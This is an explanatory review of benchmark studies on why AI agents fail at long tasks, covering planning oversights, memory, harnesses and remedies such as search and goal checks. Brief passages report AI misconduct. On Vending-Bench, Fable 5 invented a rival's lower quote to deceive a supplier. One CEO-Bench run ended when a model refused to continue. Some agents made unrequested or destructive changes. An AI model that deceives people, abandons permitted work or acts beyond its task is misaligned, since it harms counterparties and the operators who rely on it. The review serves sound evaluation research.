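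OpenAI had already found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that when the model could keep its reasoning and compact its context, it solved all six levels of cd82, the paint game in which Opus 4.7 had scored 0%. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. ARC Prize replied that its standard conditions were a fair way to compare models from different companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

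This casts doubt on some of the spring audit's examples too. GPT-5.5 noticed the mirrored movement but kept reconsidering it, as a player might after forgetting why the first answer was convincing. Lost memory is a weaker explanation for ka59, where Opus 4.7 kept its false theory from one level to the next. Nobody seems to have repeated the audit with the models' reasoning preserved, so the share of failures caused by lost memory is unknown.

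Attributing the whole gap to the harness would also be too generous to the models. The standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve a game and lets the model keep notes. Deciding what to write down depends partly on foresight, because the model has to anticipate what it will need ten turns later. If an agent knows that its reasoning will disappear, and it discovers how a key works but doesn't record it, it has overlooked something its own plan depends on. ARC Prize holds that a truly general AI should manage under these conditions. The human players didn't have this handicap, and would probably have done worse with it.

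Better harnesses did not always help earlier models. ARC Prize tested Opus 4.6 in a harness from Duke University that let the model run code to search its own history. Its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* later reported 99.95% for Opus 5 in a general-purpose agent harness. The model's official score is 30.2%, but the two scores may not be comparable, because outside developers normally have access only to the public games, which are easier.

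Before launch, ARC Prize staff expected that even a model that could finish a game would need many more actions than a person. They found that the newest models' performance was closer to all or nothing. Once a model understands how a game works, it generally carries out its plan about as efficiently as a person does. The hard part, at least in these games, was discovering the rules.

ARC Prize acknowledges that the games leave out many features of real-world tasks. They are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and each level has a definite goal. Some also include an undo key, which greatly reduces the need to think ahead because an agent can reverse its mistakes.

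### A company that can go bankrupt

*CEO-Bench*, which Chen, Narasimhan and Liu of Princeton published in June 2026, removed most of these advantages. (This is a different Chen from the one who studied four-in-a-row.) The simulation puts an agent in charge of a software company for 500 days. The company starts with no customers and a million dollars, and the agent's score is the company's cash at the end. If the cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

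The agent works one simulated week at a time and can take as many actions as it likes in each. It has 34 tools for setting prices, buying advertising, developing the product, adding computer capacity and negotiating with large customers. A database of 19 tables records what has happened so far. But the agent can't see how satisfied its customers are, what they would pay or when competitors will act. It has to infer these from sales, cancellations, support tickets and a simulated social network.

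If the agent triples its advertising in one week, it pays at once, but the new customers arrive over the following weeks. If the agent hasn't bought enough capacity, they overload the service. Their opinion of its quality falls, and some cancel when their next bill is due. The cancellations damage the company's reputation, so the next round of advertising attracts fewer people. The advertising plan depended on having enough capacity, but the failure shows up weeks later as disappointing sales.

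Caution doesn't work well either. In Claude Fable 5's best run, spending reduced its balance to about $626,000 by day 30, before the balance grew to $12.6 million. An agent that judged each week by the change in its bank balance would never have made those investments. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved more like that agent. It repeatedly cut its spending after setbacks, and it survived without making a profit.

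Chen and colleagues revised their results in July. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* had reported the earlier figures, which include much larger sums. Both sets of figures show the best of each model's three runs.

| Player | Final cash, before the July revision | Final cash, July revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.6 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | More than $1 million |
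| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | More than $1 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | No more than $1 million |
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |

No other model in the revised results finished with more than it started with. The earlier Fable 5 figure also partly reflected another model's output, because some requests in two of the three runs went to Opus 4.8 instead. The third run ended when Fable 5 refused to continue.

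The last row reflects worst on the models. The rule-based program, which uses no language model, sets its prices once, targets one group of customers, spends fixed amounts on advertising and development, and adjusts capacity to recent use. It stops all optional spending when cash falls to $100,000. Three models beat it in the earlier results, but none did after the revision.

However, the program had two advantages over the models. Chen and colleagues chose its settings by running 24 versions of it through all 500 days and keeping the best, using the same random seed that the models later faced. The program also looked up the most effective advertising channel in a table inside the simulator, while the models had to work it out from their own sales. This mattered because in the first version of the study, most models put less than 20% of their advertising money into the best of the five channels,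 which is worse than choosing at random. The program's success shows that a steady, simple policy can make a good profit in this simulation, but not that a person or a model could have found that policy at the first attempt.

*CEO Arena* (September 2026), in which companies compete with one another for 500 days, is fairer in this respect. The study chose its rule-based player's settings through a search over 75 separate worlds, then entered the player against eight language models. The player never went bankrupt and finished fourth, behind three of the models. Models can therefore beat well-chosen fixed rules at running a simulated business, but most of those tested did not.

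### Reading a bankruptcy

CEO-Bench runs by the same model could end very differently. In the first version of the study, GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its three runs and finished the third with $21.3 million. In the revised results, even the strongest models did not make a profit consistently. A model that makes a profit in one run has at least some ability to manage the company, so its failures look more like unreliability than a fixed limit. In METR's data, by contrast, repeated attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail.

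Claude Opus 4.8 made a less obvious mistake in its best run. It built up more customers than Fable 5, then lost all of them partway through the simulation. In the first version of the study, a run with the same pattern still ended with $27.8 million, more than any other model had at the time. The agent's notes from that earlier run describe a switch to "harvesting", in which it cut costs and lived on what it had already earned. Winding a company down makes sense when the simulation is about to end, but doing it halfway through gives up months of possible revenue. The customer numbers alone don't show whether the agent weighed that revenue and chose wrongly or never considered it.

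Chen and colleagues measured foresight more directly by asking the agents each week to predict how much cash they would have four weeks later. Opus 4.8 made the smallest errors in the opening weeks, and the stronger models generally predicted better than the weaker ones. The best agents also wrote their own forecasting programs. Opus 4.8, for example, simulated its cash under several scenarios, from disastrous to optimistic, before deciding how much to spend on growth. This is full lookahead, although the simulation could be no more accurate than the agent's guesses about its customers.

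In the first version of the study, the task became much easier when Chen and colleagues removed the competitors, so much of the difficulty came from a market that kept changing. They also shortened the simulation from 500 days to 50, and only GPT-5.5 made a profit. Most of the models should have done better if they had failed only because 500 days is a long time, so this result weakens the case for a horizon limit. It does not rule one out, because 50 days may be too short for investments to pay off. Fable 5 still had large losses on day 30 of its most successful run.

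Memory complicates CEO-Bench as well. At the start of each simulated week, the harness clears the agent's history, leaving only its instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. An agent that doesn't record a research project or an unusual billing date has to find it again in the database. Chen and colleagues chose this design because the open-source harnesses they tried could not reliably manage the context of a 500-day run. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took fewer actions per day and earned less when run in their developers' own coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. Chen and colleagues suspect that those harnesses' instructions suit software engineering better than management.

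CEO-Bench has no human score. Chen and colleagues give a rough estimate that a company could in principle earn about $2.2 billion, but nobody has demonstrated a strategy that comes close. The July results also predate GPT-6 Astra, and after what happened with ARC-AGI-3, it would be unwise to assume that newer models would still lose to the rule-based program.

### A vending machine for a year

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, has run a simpler simulation for longer. In the original Vending-Bench paper, from early 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had agents run a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made money in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or went off on long tangents from which they rarely recovered.

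Some of these errors closely fit the definition of a planning oversight. An agent can restock a machine only after the goods arrive, and one that assumes they arrived on the expected delivery date has overlooked that precondition. Forgotten orders look more like memory failures. However, Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when an agent's context window filled up, so a full context window doesn't seem to explain them.

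The current version, Vending-Bench 2, is harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds among the additions. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs described one run in which GPT-5.1, from November 2025, paid a supplier before receiving the details of the order. The supplier had gone out of business. The agent hadn't checked for this before paying, and it couldn't get the money back.

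Newer models earn much more than their predecessors, though progress hasn't been steady. TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in July 2026, the highest balance on the leaderboard at the time. Fable 5 had averaged about $5,700. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, more than five times Opus 5's average. That estimate isn't based on a person playing the game, and a real player might also misjudge suppliers and deliveries.

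A higher balance also doesn't always mean better planning. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessor but behaved more honestly. A post reproduced on Backlist attributes the lower earnings partly to the model's weakness against adversarial agents. Fable 5, released soon afterwards, went back to deception. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how it invented a lower quote from a rival distributor to push a supplier's price down. Such a lie can raise the final balance without the agent foreseeing anything about its stock, deliveries or cash.

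## Studies that classify failed runs

A final bank balance reveals little about why an agent ran its company badly. To find out, several research teams have read through agents' trajectories and assigned a cause to each failure. Their percentages are not directly comparable because the teams define "planning" differently. Many of the labels also come from another language model.

### Making the same task longer

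Wang and colleagues introduced the HORIZON tests in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026). Unlike METR's tasks, HORIZON's come in several lengths, which the researchers create by extending short tasks. Each extension of an operating-system or database task adds steps that even an optimal agent couldn't skip, typically one or two permission checks or two or three filters. For web and robot tasks, the researchers join several short tasks into one. An agent on a shopping site, for example, has to find out what customers think of a brush, then look up the cost of the latest cancelled order and of the latest pending one.

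The researchers ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, and collected 3,132 trajectories, 1,995 of which failed. Success dropped sharply beyond a certain task length rather than declining evenly. The drop came very early for web and robot tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks. In the robot tests, which simulated two arms and three coloured cubes, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%.

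Independent slips would produce a gentler decline. For example, four independent tasks that each have a 93% chance of success would all succeed 75% of the time. A limit on how far ahead a model can plan would produce a steep curve like HORIZON's, but METR's curves are flat.

But the design of the tests could also explain much of the steepness. In the robot tests, the model wrote its whole plan before the simulator ran it, so the model couldn't notice a dropped cube. For the web and operating-system tests, Wang and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would exaggerate the first drop. One web trajectory ended because the agent reached a limit of 60 steps, and a longer job is more likely to hit such a limit. METR's definition of a long task also excludes bundles of unrelated tasks.

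Wang and colleagues also argue that stronger base models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, partly because the gap between their two models narrowed on tasks past the point where performance collapsed. But two models that fail almost every task will get similar scores for that reason alone. Testing the claim would require a series of models of increasing strength, and HORIZON compared only two, neither of which was among the strongest available in April 2026.

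### What counts as a planning error

A language model then sorted the failed runs into seven categories. Three concern what the agent knew: memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions. The others are misread instructions, trouble with a changing environment, the accumulation of earlier errors, and planning errors.

| Setting | Runs | Success rate | Planning errors, share of failures | Next largest category |
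|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | 135 | 42% | 95% | Not given |
| Database | 84 | 37% | 79% | False assumption, 8% |
| Web | 767 | 24% | 75% | Environment, 11% |
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40% | 37% | Instruction, 26% |

Planning errors make up slightly more than half of all the failures. But the category includes syntax errors and wrong command options, which James Reason would often class as slips, as well as skipped prerequisites and steps in a bad order. The percentages don't separate these slips from planning oversights. The figure for robots is as high as 95% partly because a model that only writes a plan has few other ways to fail.

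The example closest to the firewall job is a database migration in which the agent deletes the backup before the data transfer is complete. When the migration fails, it has nothing to restore from. This is a clear planning oversight, because the agent could have foreseen when it deleted the backup that the unfinished transfer might fail. The example is probably an illustration rather than a recorded run, since HORIZON's own database tasks only ask for queries, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake.

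To check the labels, two experts independently classified 40 failed runs, and the researchers compared the language model's labels with one person's. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.61 between the two people and 0.84 between the model and the person. If chance would produce 35% agreement, these values correspond to agreement on about 75% and 90% of runs. With only 40 runs, the true value for the two people could plausibly lie between 0.4 and 0.8. Close agreement with one person is also weak evidence that the model's labels are right when a second person would often have chosen different ones.

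Some of the examples may be mislabeled. In three of the operating-system traces, the agent suddenly counts the files in /etc, a system folder, and the commentary describes this as abandoning the task. But Wang and colleagues made these tasks by adding steps to an existing question, which may well have been "How many files are in /etc?"

The categories also overlap. A run in which an agent forgets a constraint and then makes a plan that violates it could be classified under either forgetting or planning. The published shares add up to about 100%, so each run apparently received one main label.

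Some of the paper's conclusions go beyond its figures. It calls catastrophic forgetting a dominant bottleneck, but its breakdown by model shows that forgetting could account for at most 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. It also says that the mix of failures changes as tasks get longer, but it breaks the mix down only by setting and model. The captions name two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, presumably by mistake, since the run counts match those of the newer pair.

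On operating-system tasks, planning errors accounted for 58% of GPT-5-mini's failures, but environment and instruction problems together accounted for 68% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. If planning errors were the characteristic failure of language models, they should have caused most of the failures in both models.

### Following a correct plan

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) separated planning from execution more directly by giving agents a plan that people had already checked. They used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. With these plans, agents succeeded on only 36.4% of tasks using GPT-5-nano (a small 2025 model), 29.2% using Claude Haiku 4.5, and 17.3% using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

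When GPT-5-nano wrote its own plans in PDDL, it left out only 2.2% of the steps in the human plans, and agents that followed its plans did nearly as well as those that followed the human ones. Most of the visible problems appeared when it carried out the plans. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page, and 32% of its jumps to a web address led to a page that didn't exist. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck.

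However, the human plans averaged only three steps for tasks that took about seven actions. The model still had to work out which filter to set before which click, and HORIZON would count a wrong choice as a planning error. The same failed run could therefore support opposite conclusions in the two studies.

Aghzal and colleagues also let the agent revise its plan once after trying the site. The revised plans worked much better, although they resembled the human plans less. The first plans were apparently worse because the agent didn't know how the site worked, which is not an oversight if it could find that out only by trying.

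### Plans that nobody carries out

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, instead tested planning without execution. A model receives a request and a list of tools and writes a plan, which a language model grades. In one version, the tested model writes the complete plan at the start. In the other, it sees the record of a half-finished task and chooses the next one to three actions. The table shows four of the 12 models they tested.

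| Model | Correct complete plans | Complete plans that violate a constraint | Complete plans with a logic error | Correct next actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 19.5% | 43.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 74.5% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 64.1% | 24.4% | 11.4% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 71.3% | 16.7% | 6.9% | 80.1% |

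"Logic error" is the category closest to a planning oversight, because it covers missing prerequisites, impossible orders and circular dependencies. Such errors fell from 36.4% of GPT-4o's complete plans to 6.3% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in much more than size, so this comparison doesn't test scaling, but it makes a permanent weakness in stronger models less plausible. In GPT-5's plans, violated constraints were more than twice as common as logic errors. Forgetting over a long run can't explain those violations, because the model wrote each plan in a single response with the instructions in its context.

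When Sun and colleagues added tools that looked useful but weren't, the share of GPT-5's complete plans that were correct fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, even though nothing the correct plan depended on had changed. Its performance at choosing next actions fell by less than seven percentage points. A harness that offers an agent dozens of tools may therefore cause some failures that look like poor planning.

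The researchers also made some tasks impossible to see whether the models would refuse them. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% and 19%. When the researchers removed a tool that the task required, GPT-5 refused 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16%. Both models were better at noticing contradictory requirements than missing information or a missing tool, which fits the idea that oversights concentrate on unstated dependencies, like the firewall agent's need for port 22. But GPT-5 refused 89% of the tasks that relied on inaccessible visual evidence, more than in any other group, so it doesn't always overlook what is absent.

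### Failing a task the model can do

Some failures can't reflect a missing ability, because the same model succeeds on another attempt. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) examines these cases using data from Toolathlon, in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and software tasks three times. (This is not the Lee who wrote about the difficulty of measuring AI performance.) All three attempts succeeded for 12.5% of model-task pairs, all three failed for 65%, and the results were mixed for the other 22.5%.

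Lee interprets the consistent failures as gaps in capability and the mixed results as unreliability. Three attempts are too few to distinguish the two precisely, since a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail all three about half the time.

To explain the mixed results, Lee identified the tools that most successful runs of a task had used, counting only runs by models from other families. The measure of how closely a run followed this standard set was

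number of tools in both sets / number of tools in either set.

If the standard tools are A, B and C, and a run used A, B and D, it scores 2/4, or 0.5. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. The two kinds of run were hard to tell apart in the first half and differed clearly only towards the end. Each call to a non-standard tool made the next call 23 percentage points more likely to be non-standard. Lee concludes that runs usually fail through gradual drift rather than one decisive early mistake.

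A simpler explanation could account for at least part of the late gap. Successful runs usually include calls to the tools that finish the job, such as one that writes the final file. A failed run may never reach that point, so failing would itself lower its score. Lee's own example also fits the drift account poorly, because it looks like a single mistake followed by a long struggle. GLM-4.6 made the same first five choices in a successful run and a failed one. The successful run finished at step 6, whereas the other fetched a web page in the wrong format and made 32 more non-standard calls.

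In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, but two people read each run and made the final decisions, with agreement (kappa) between 0.78 and 0.94. In half of the runs, the model had made its decisive error by step 7. Half were unrecoverable by around step 12, and the first outward sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

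These findings conflict less than they seem to. An agent can hold a false belief for many steps while still using the usual tools, and Lee's measure wouldn't detect it. Zhao and colleagues chose the decisive error after seeing the whole run, and hindsight can make an early choice look more important than it was. The label "unrecoverable" also means only that the agent did not recover, even if it could have.

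Better models were more consistent in Lee's data. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved some tasks, but none on all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, solved 57% of tasks at least once and 31% every time, so it failed at least once on nearly half of the tasks it had solved.

### Oversights that recur

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, collected more than 60 named kinds of error from 27 papers and grouped them into six clusters: tool calls, planning under constraints, long tasks, cooperation between agents, safety, and faults in the tests themselves. They mainly observe that success on the parts of a task doesn't guarantee success on the whole. In TravelPlanner, a test of multi-day itineraries, GPT-4 often satisfied individual constraints but produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time.

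That contrast doesn't necessarily indicate a separate weakness. A model that independently satisfied each of ten constraints 80% of the time would satisfy all ten only 11% of the time. Later systems also did much better, with o1-preview reaching about 10% and a model combined with a formal checker about 65%. Albayaydh and colleagues acknowledge that such figures date quickly. They wrote in July 2026 that frontier models complete fewer than 10% of tasks longer than about four hours, which was already out of date. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in February.

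Agreement between lists of error types shows that researchers notice the same errors, but it doesn't show how common those errors are. Two further studies help a little with measuring that. *WorldBench* (2026) sorts failures by how they ended, including unrequested changes and runs that reached the step limit. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as failed if the agent calls tools in a forbidden order, even when the final state is correct. None of its 19 models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, succeeded on more than 40% of tasks, but that figure reflects every kind of failure, not just wrong order.

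The table brings together seven recurring oversights. The frequencies come from different models and tasks, so they can't be ranked against one another.

| Oversight | Example | Source of the example | Frequency, where measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed precondition | A robot arm tries to grasp a second cube while still holding the first | Wang and colleagues | With a required tool removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to refuse 84% of tasks and GPT-5 25% (Sun and colleagues) |
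| Wrong order | An agent confirms a booking before checking that the room is free | Yang and colleagues | Not measured separately; logic errors of all kinds affected 6.3% of GPT-5's complete plans (Sun and colleagues) |
| Destroying a needed resource | An agent drops the backup before the data transfer is complete | Wang and colleagues | Not measured |
| Forgotten constraint | Told to buy only new goods, an agent later adds a renewed item to the cart | Wang and colleagues | At most 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude 4 Sonnet's (Wang and colleagues) |
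| Outdated picture of the state | A command fails, and the agent continues as if it had worked | Wang and colleagues | 17% of operating-system failures, including changes the agent couldn't have foreseen (Wang and colleagues) |
| No budget | Agents store email attachments until the mail server stops working | *Agents of Chaos*, as cited by Wang and colleagues | Reaching the step limit: up to 43% of failures for EuroLLM-9B, a small model (*WorldBench*) |
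| No stopping rule | A web agent repeats a failed action despite the feedback | Aghzal and colleagues | 10.4% of GPT-5-nano's failures (Aghzal and colleagues) |

The third row shows the most important gap, because destroying something the plan still needs is often the hardest oversight to repair. *WorldBench* reports many unrequested changes by every agent it tested, but an agent can change the wrong record without harming its own plan.

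The last two rows describe symptoms as much as causes. A run may reach its step limit because the agent ignored its budget or because it was confused from the start. An agent can also stop too soon. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) calls it "premature completion" when an agent declares a task finished while an explicit requirement is visibly unmet. Sun and colleagues found an error of this kind in only 0.8% of GPT-5's answers about what to do next.

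### Is planning the main cause?

HORIZON finds characteristic planning oversights in three of its four settings. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, by a different Wang and colleagues, also finds them and attributes failures to short-sighted early choices. Aghzal and colleagues attribute failures mainly to execution. Zhao and colleagues attribute most failures to "epistemic" errors, which concern what the agent knows and how it uses evidence. Lee attributes many failures to chance. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) reports that agents often leave a valid path, even after finding the tools that would advance the task, and then fail to return to it.

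Part of the disagreement is about terminology. An agent that assumes a folder exists without checking, and builds six steps on that assumption, has made an epistemic error. This is also a planning oversight, because the agent missed a precondition that one command would have revealed. Similarly, Aghzal and colleagues classify a wrong click as an execution error, while Wang and colleagues can classify it as a planning error.

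The tasks also differ. Little can go wrong except the plan when a simulated robot has four exact commands, but an agent on a live website can fail in many ways while carrying out a good plan. Most of the models are also small or date from 2025, and the audit of ARC-AGI-3 failures shows that a diagnosis can quickly become outdated.

The broad categories make planning oversights look more common than they are because they include typing mistakes and failures caused by facts the agent could not have known. But some oversights are classified under other headings, such as environment, false assumption and epistemic error. To count oversights properly, a researcher would have to check whether the agent in each failed run had the relevant fact, or could have looked it up, before it acted. Comparing agents with people would require classifying people's failures on the same tasks in the same way.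 Albayaydh and colleagues note that few of the papers they reviewed compare agents' failures with what researchers already know about human error.

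## Experiments that add lookahead, memory or checks

To see how help changes an agent's behavior, researchers add something such as a simulator or a checking step and run the same tasks again. The original trajectory may show that the agent ignored a fact in its context, but not what it would have done with that help.

If a small aid removes an oversight, the model had the knowledge but failed to use it. A deeper limit is more likely if no aid helps.

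Both inferences can be wrong. An aid may do the planning for the model, as a warning about the lockout would for the firewall agent. Most aids also let the model write more before it acts, so a gain may come from the extra computation. And an aid can fail because it is poorly designed or addresses the wrong cause. For example, a reminder about dependencies won't help an agent that has misread its instructions.

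### A search program around the model

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang and colleagues follow their theorem about greedy choices with a remedy, FLARE, which puts a search program around the model. When an agent has to find where a film's director studied, FLARE works as follows:

1. The model proposes up to eight relations to follow, such as "director" or "filming location".
2. The program simulates routes up to three moves long, using the real graph to determine where each move leads.
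3. The model compares the simulated routes and scores them. The program passes each score back to every move on the route, so the value of a move is the average score of the routes that include it.
4. After 16 simulations, the agent makes the first move with the highest value. It then plans again from its new position.

The program also has to decide which moves deserve more simulations. It picks the move with the highest value of

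average score + 1.4 × √(ln *N* / (*n* + 1)),

where *N* is the number of simulations from this position so far and *n* is the number that tried this move. Suppose that after ten simulations, "director" has an average of 0.7 from six tries and "filming location" has 0.4 from two. The formula gives 1.50 for "director" and 1.63 for "filming location", so the program looks at the filming location again in case it has underrated it. The final choice uses only the averages, which favour "director".

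Wang and colleagues tested FLARE with LLaMA 3.1 8B and 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Averaged over the four models and two agent frameworks, accuracy rose from 59.8% with greedy selection to 71.8% with FLARE on CWQ, and from 78.2% to 89.9% on WebQSP. Across three sets of questions, the share of first moves that led into a trap fell from 55.6% to 17.8%. When FLARE still failed, the agent had more often looped or stopped too early.

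Replanning after every move may matter less than the search itself. In the household simulation ALFWorld, FLARE succeeded on 77.8% of tasks, while a similar search that followed its whole plan without replanning succeeded on 73.5%. With 200 tasks, that gap could easily be due to chance.

The models could evidently tell a good route from a bad one once the program had laid out both. But the program traced the routes on the real graph, so the models didn't have to predict where each one led. The firewall agent would have similar help if it could try each command on a copy of the server and see whether the connection dropped. If it then chose a different command, that would show it knows a lost connection is bad, but not that it could have predicted the loss.

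### A simulator that the model may ignore

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that can read images a tool for trying out actions in an exact copy of the environment. The models could choose whether to use it. The tasks included navigating rooms, moving objects with a robot arm and playing Sokoban.

Access to the simulator lowered the overall success rate of six models and left one unchanged. GPT-5, the strongest model, improved only from 47% to 48%, and it used the simulator in 21% of tasks. Low use can't fully explain these results, because Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in almost every task and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues forced the models to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every kind of task.

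Both studies tested GPT-4o. It gained 8 to 15 percentage points when FLARE's program ran the search, but lost 4 when it had to manage the simulator itself. The tasks differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of FLARE's benefit comes from the program's control of the search. Qian and colleagues likewise attribute the problem to deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it.

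However, the forced condition may be unfair to the models. In the procedure, a simulated action uses up a turn, as a real one does, so mandatory simulation could leave an agent with too few real moves. Qian and colleagues also didn't test Claude or Gemini models, or anything newer than GPT-5.

### Checking a goal before pursuing it

*Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) targets missed preconditions by adding a stack of goals to ReAct, a common agent design in which the model repeatedly writes a thought, acts and reads the result. The overall task sits at the bottom of the stack, and the agent works on the goal at the top.

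The same model checks the top goal when it becomes active, after a failed action and after an important change in the environment. It judges whether the goal still serves the overall task and is feasible now. If a prerequisite is missing, the harness puts it on top of the stack. If the goal no longer serves the task, the agent returns to the goal below. After two failures in a row on the same goal, the model also has to diagnose the cause, which may lead to a new prerequisite, another try or a return to the goal below. Returning changes only the plan, since the harness can't undo actions.

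In an invented household example, the task is to put a hot potato on the dining table, and the potato is on the counter.

| Stack, with the active goal last | Result of the check | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Put a hot potato on the table | Not feasible: the potato is cold | Add "heat the potato" |
| Put a hot potato on the table; heat the potato | Useful, but not feasible: the agent isn't holding the potato | Add "take the potato" |
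| Put a hot potato on the table; heat the potato; take the potato | Useful and feasible | The agent takes the potato, and the goal comes off the stack |
| Put a hot potato on the table; heat the potato | Useful and feasible | The agent heats the potato in the microwave, and the goal comes off the stack |
| Put a hot potato on the table | Feasible | The agent puts the potato on the table |

Liu and colleagues compared the loop with plain ReAct in ALFWorld, AppWorld and ScienceWorld. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated phone apps, and ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments. The table shows the success rate with ReAct first, followed by the rate with the loop.

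| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | 17% → 36% | 49% → 50% | 60% → 66% |
| AppWorld, challenge | 9% → 31% | 30% → 32% | 56% → 60% |
| ALFWorld | 81% → 87% | 85% → 95% | 84% → 95% |
| ScienceWorld | 33% → 47% | 51% → 57% | 58% → 72% |

Every result improved, though GPT-4o completed only two more of the 168 normal AppWorld tasks. The largest gains were on AppWorld with the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to settle a shared dinner bill through a payment app. With ReAct, it tried to use the app without logging in, then alternated between unauthorised requests and faulty logins until it ran out of steps. With the loop, it made the same first mistake, but the check then identified the missing login, and the agent completed the task.

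The check therefore repaired this oversight but didn't prevent it. It also runs when a goal first becomes active, and evidently didn't catch the missing login then. The ReAct agent's instructions already explained how to log in, so both agents had that information. But the AppWorld instructions for checking the overall task named a missing login as the only thing to look for, which came close to giving the model the answer instead of leaving it to find the precondition itself.

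The ALFWorld results are better evidence of unused knowledge, because a much smaller aid did almost as well as the full loop for two of the models. With this aid, called ReflAct, the model writes one sentence before each action about how the current state relates to the goal. Qwen3.5-9B solved 116 of the 134 tasks with ReflAct and 117 with the full loop, and GPT-4o solved 125 and 127, respectively. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 clearly benefited from the rest of the loop, which raised its total from 116 to 127.

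Without the check before acting, the rest of the stack can hurt performance: Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on ALFWorld fell to 76%, below plain ReAct. On ScienceWorld, the full loop used 2.4 times as many tokens as ReAct with the same model. Liu and colleagues did not test ReAct with an equal token budget, so some of the gain there may come from more computation.

### Handing the planning to a planner

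In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) left all the planning to a conventional planner. The model translates a task from plain English into PDDL, and the planner finds the plan. A validator reports errors, and the model can call on specialised prompts to repair the syntax or add a missing constraint, for up to four rounds. They have since updated the study with newer models, and the table shows success rates on four PlanBench tests.

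| Test | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Disguised logistics | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |

GPT-5.4's perfect scores show that it could describe the actions, preconditions and effects correctly, but it had difficulty working out a plan from them. Gemini 3 Flash had no such difficulty, although it also generates text token by token. GPT-5.4's difficulty on these tests was therefore not due to a limit common to all language models.

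GPT-5.4's low score without help may not reflect a limit of the model. It averaged 28% on the four tests, while the much smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, also without help. GPT-5.4 probably scored lower because it ran with little or no extended reasoning, but La Malfa and colleagues don't state the setting. If that is the reason, the planner made up for reasoning that GPT-5.4 could have done itself.

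The scores are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5-mini graded the answers against reference solutions, and grading the same answers three times changed GPT-5.4's unaided scores by 7 percentage points on average. This variation is far too small to explain the gaps in the table.

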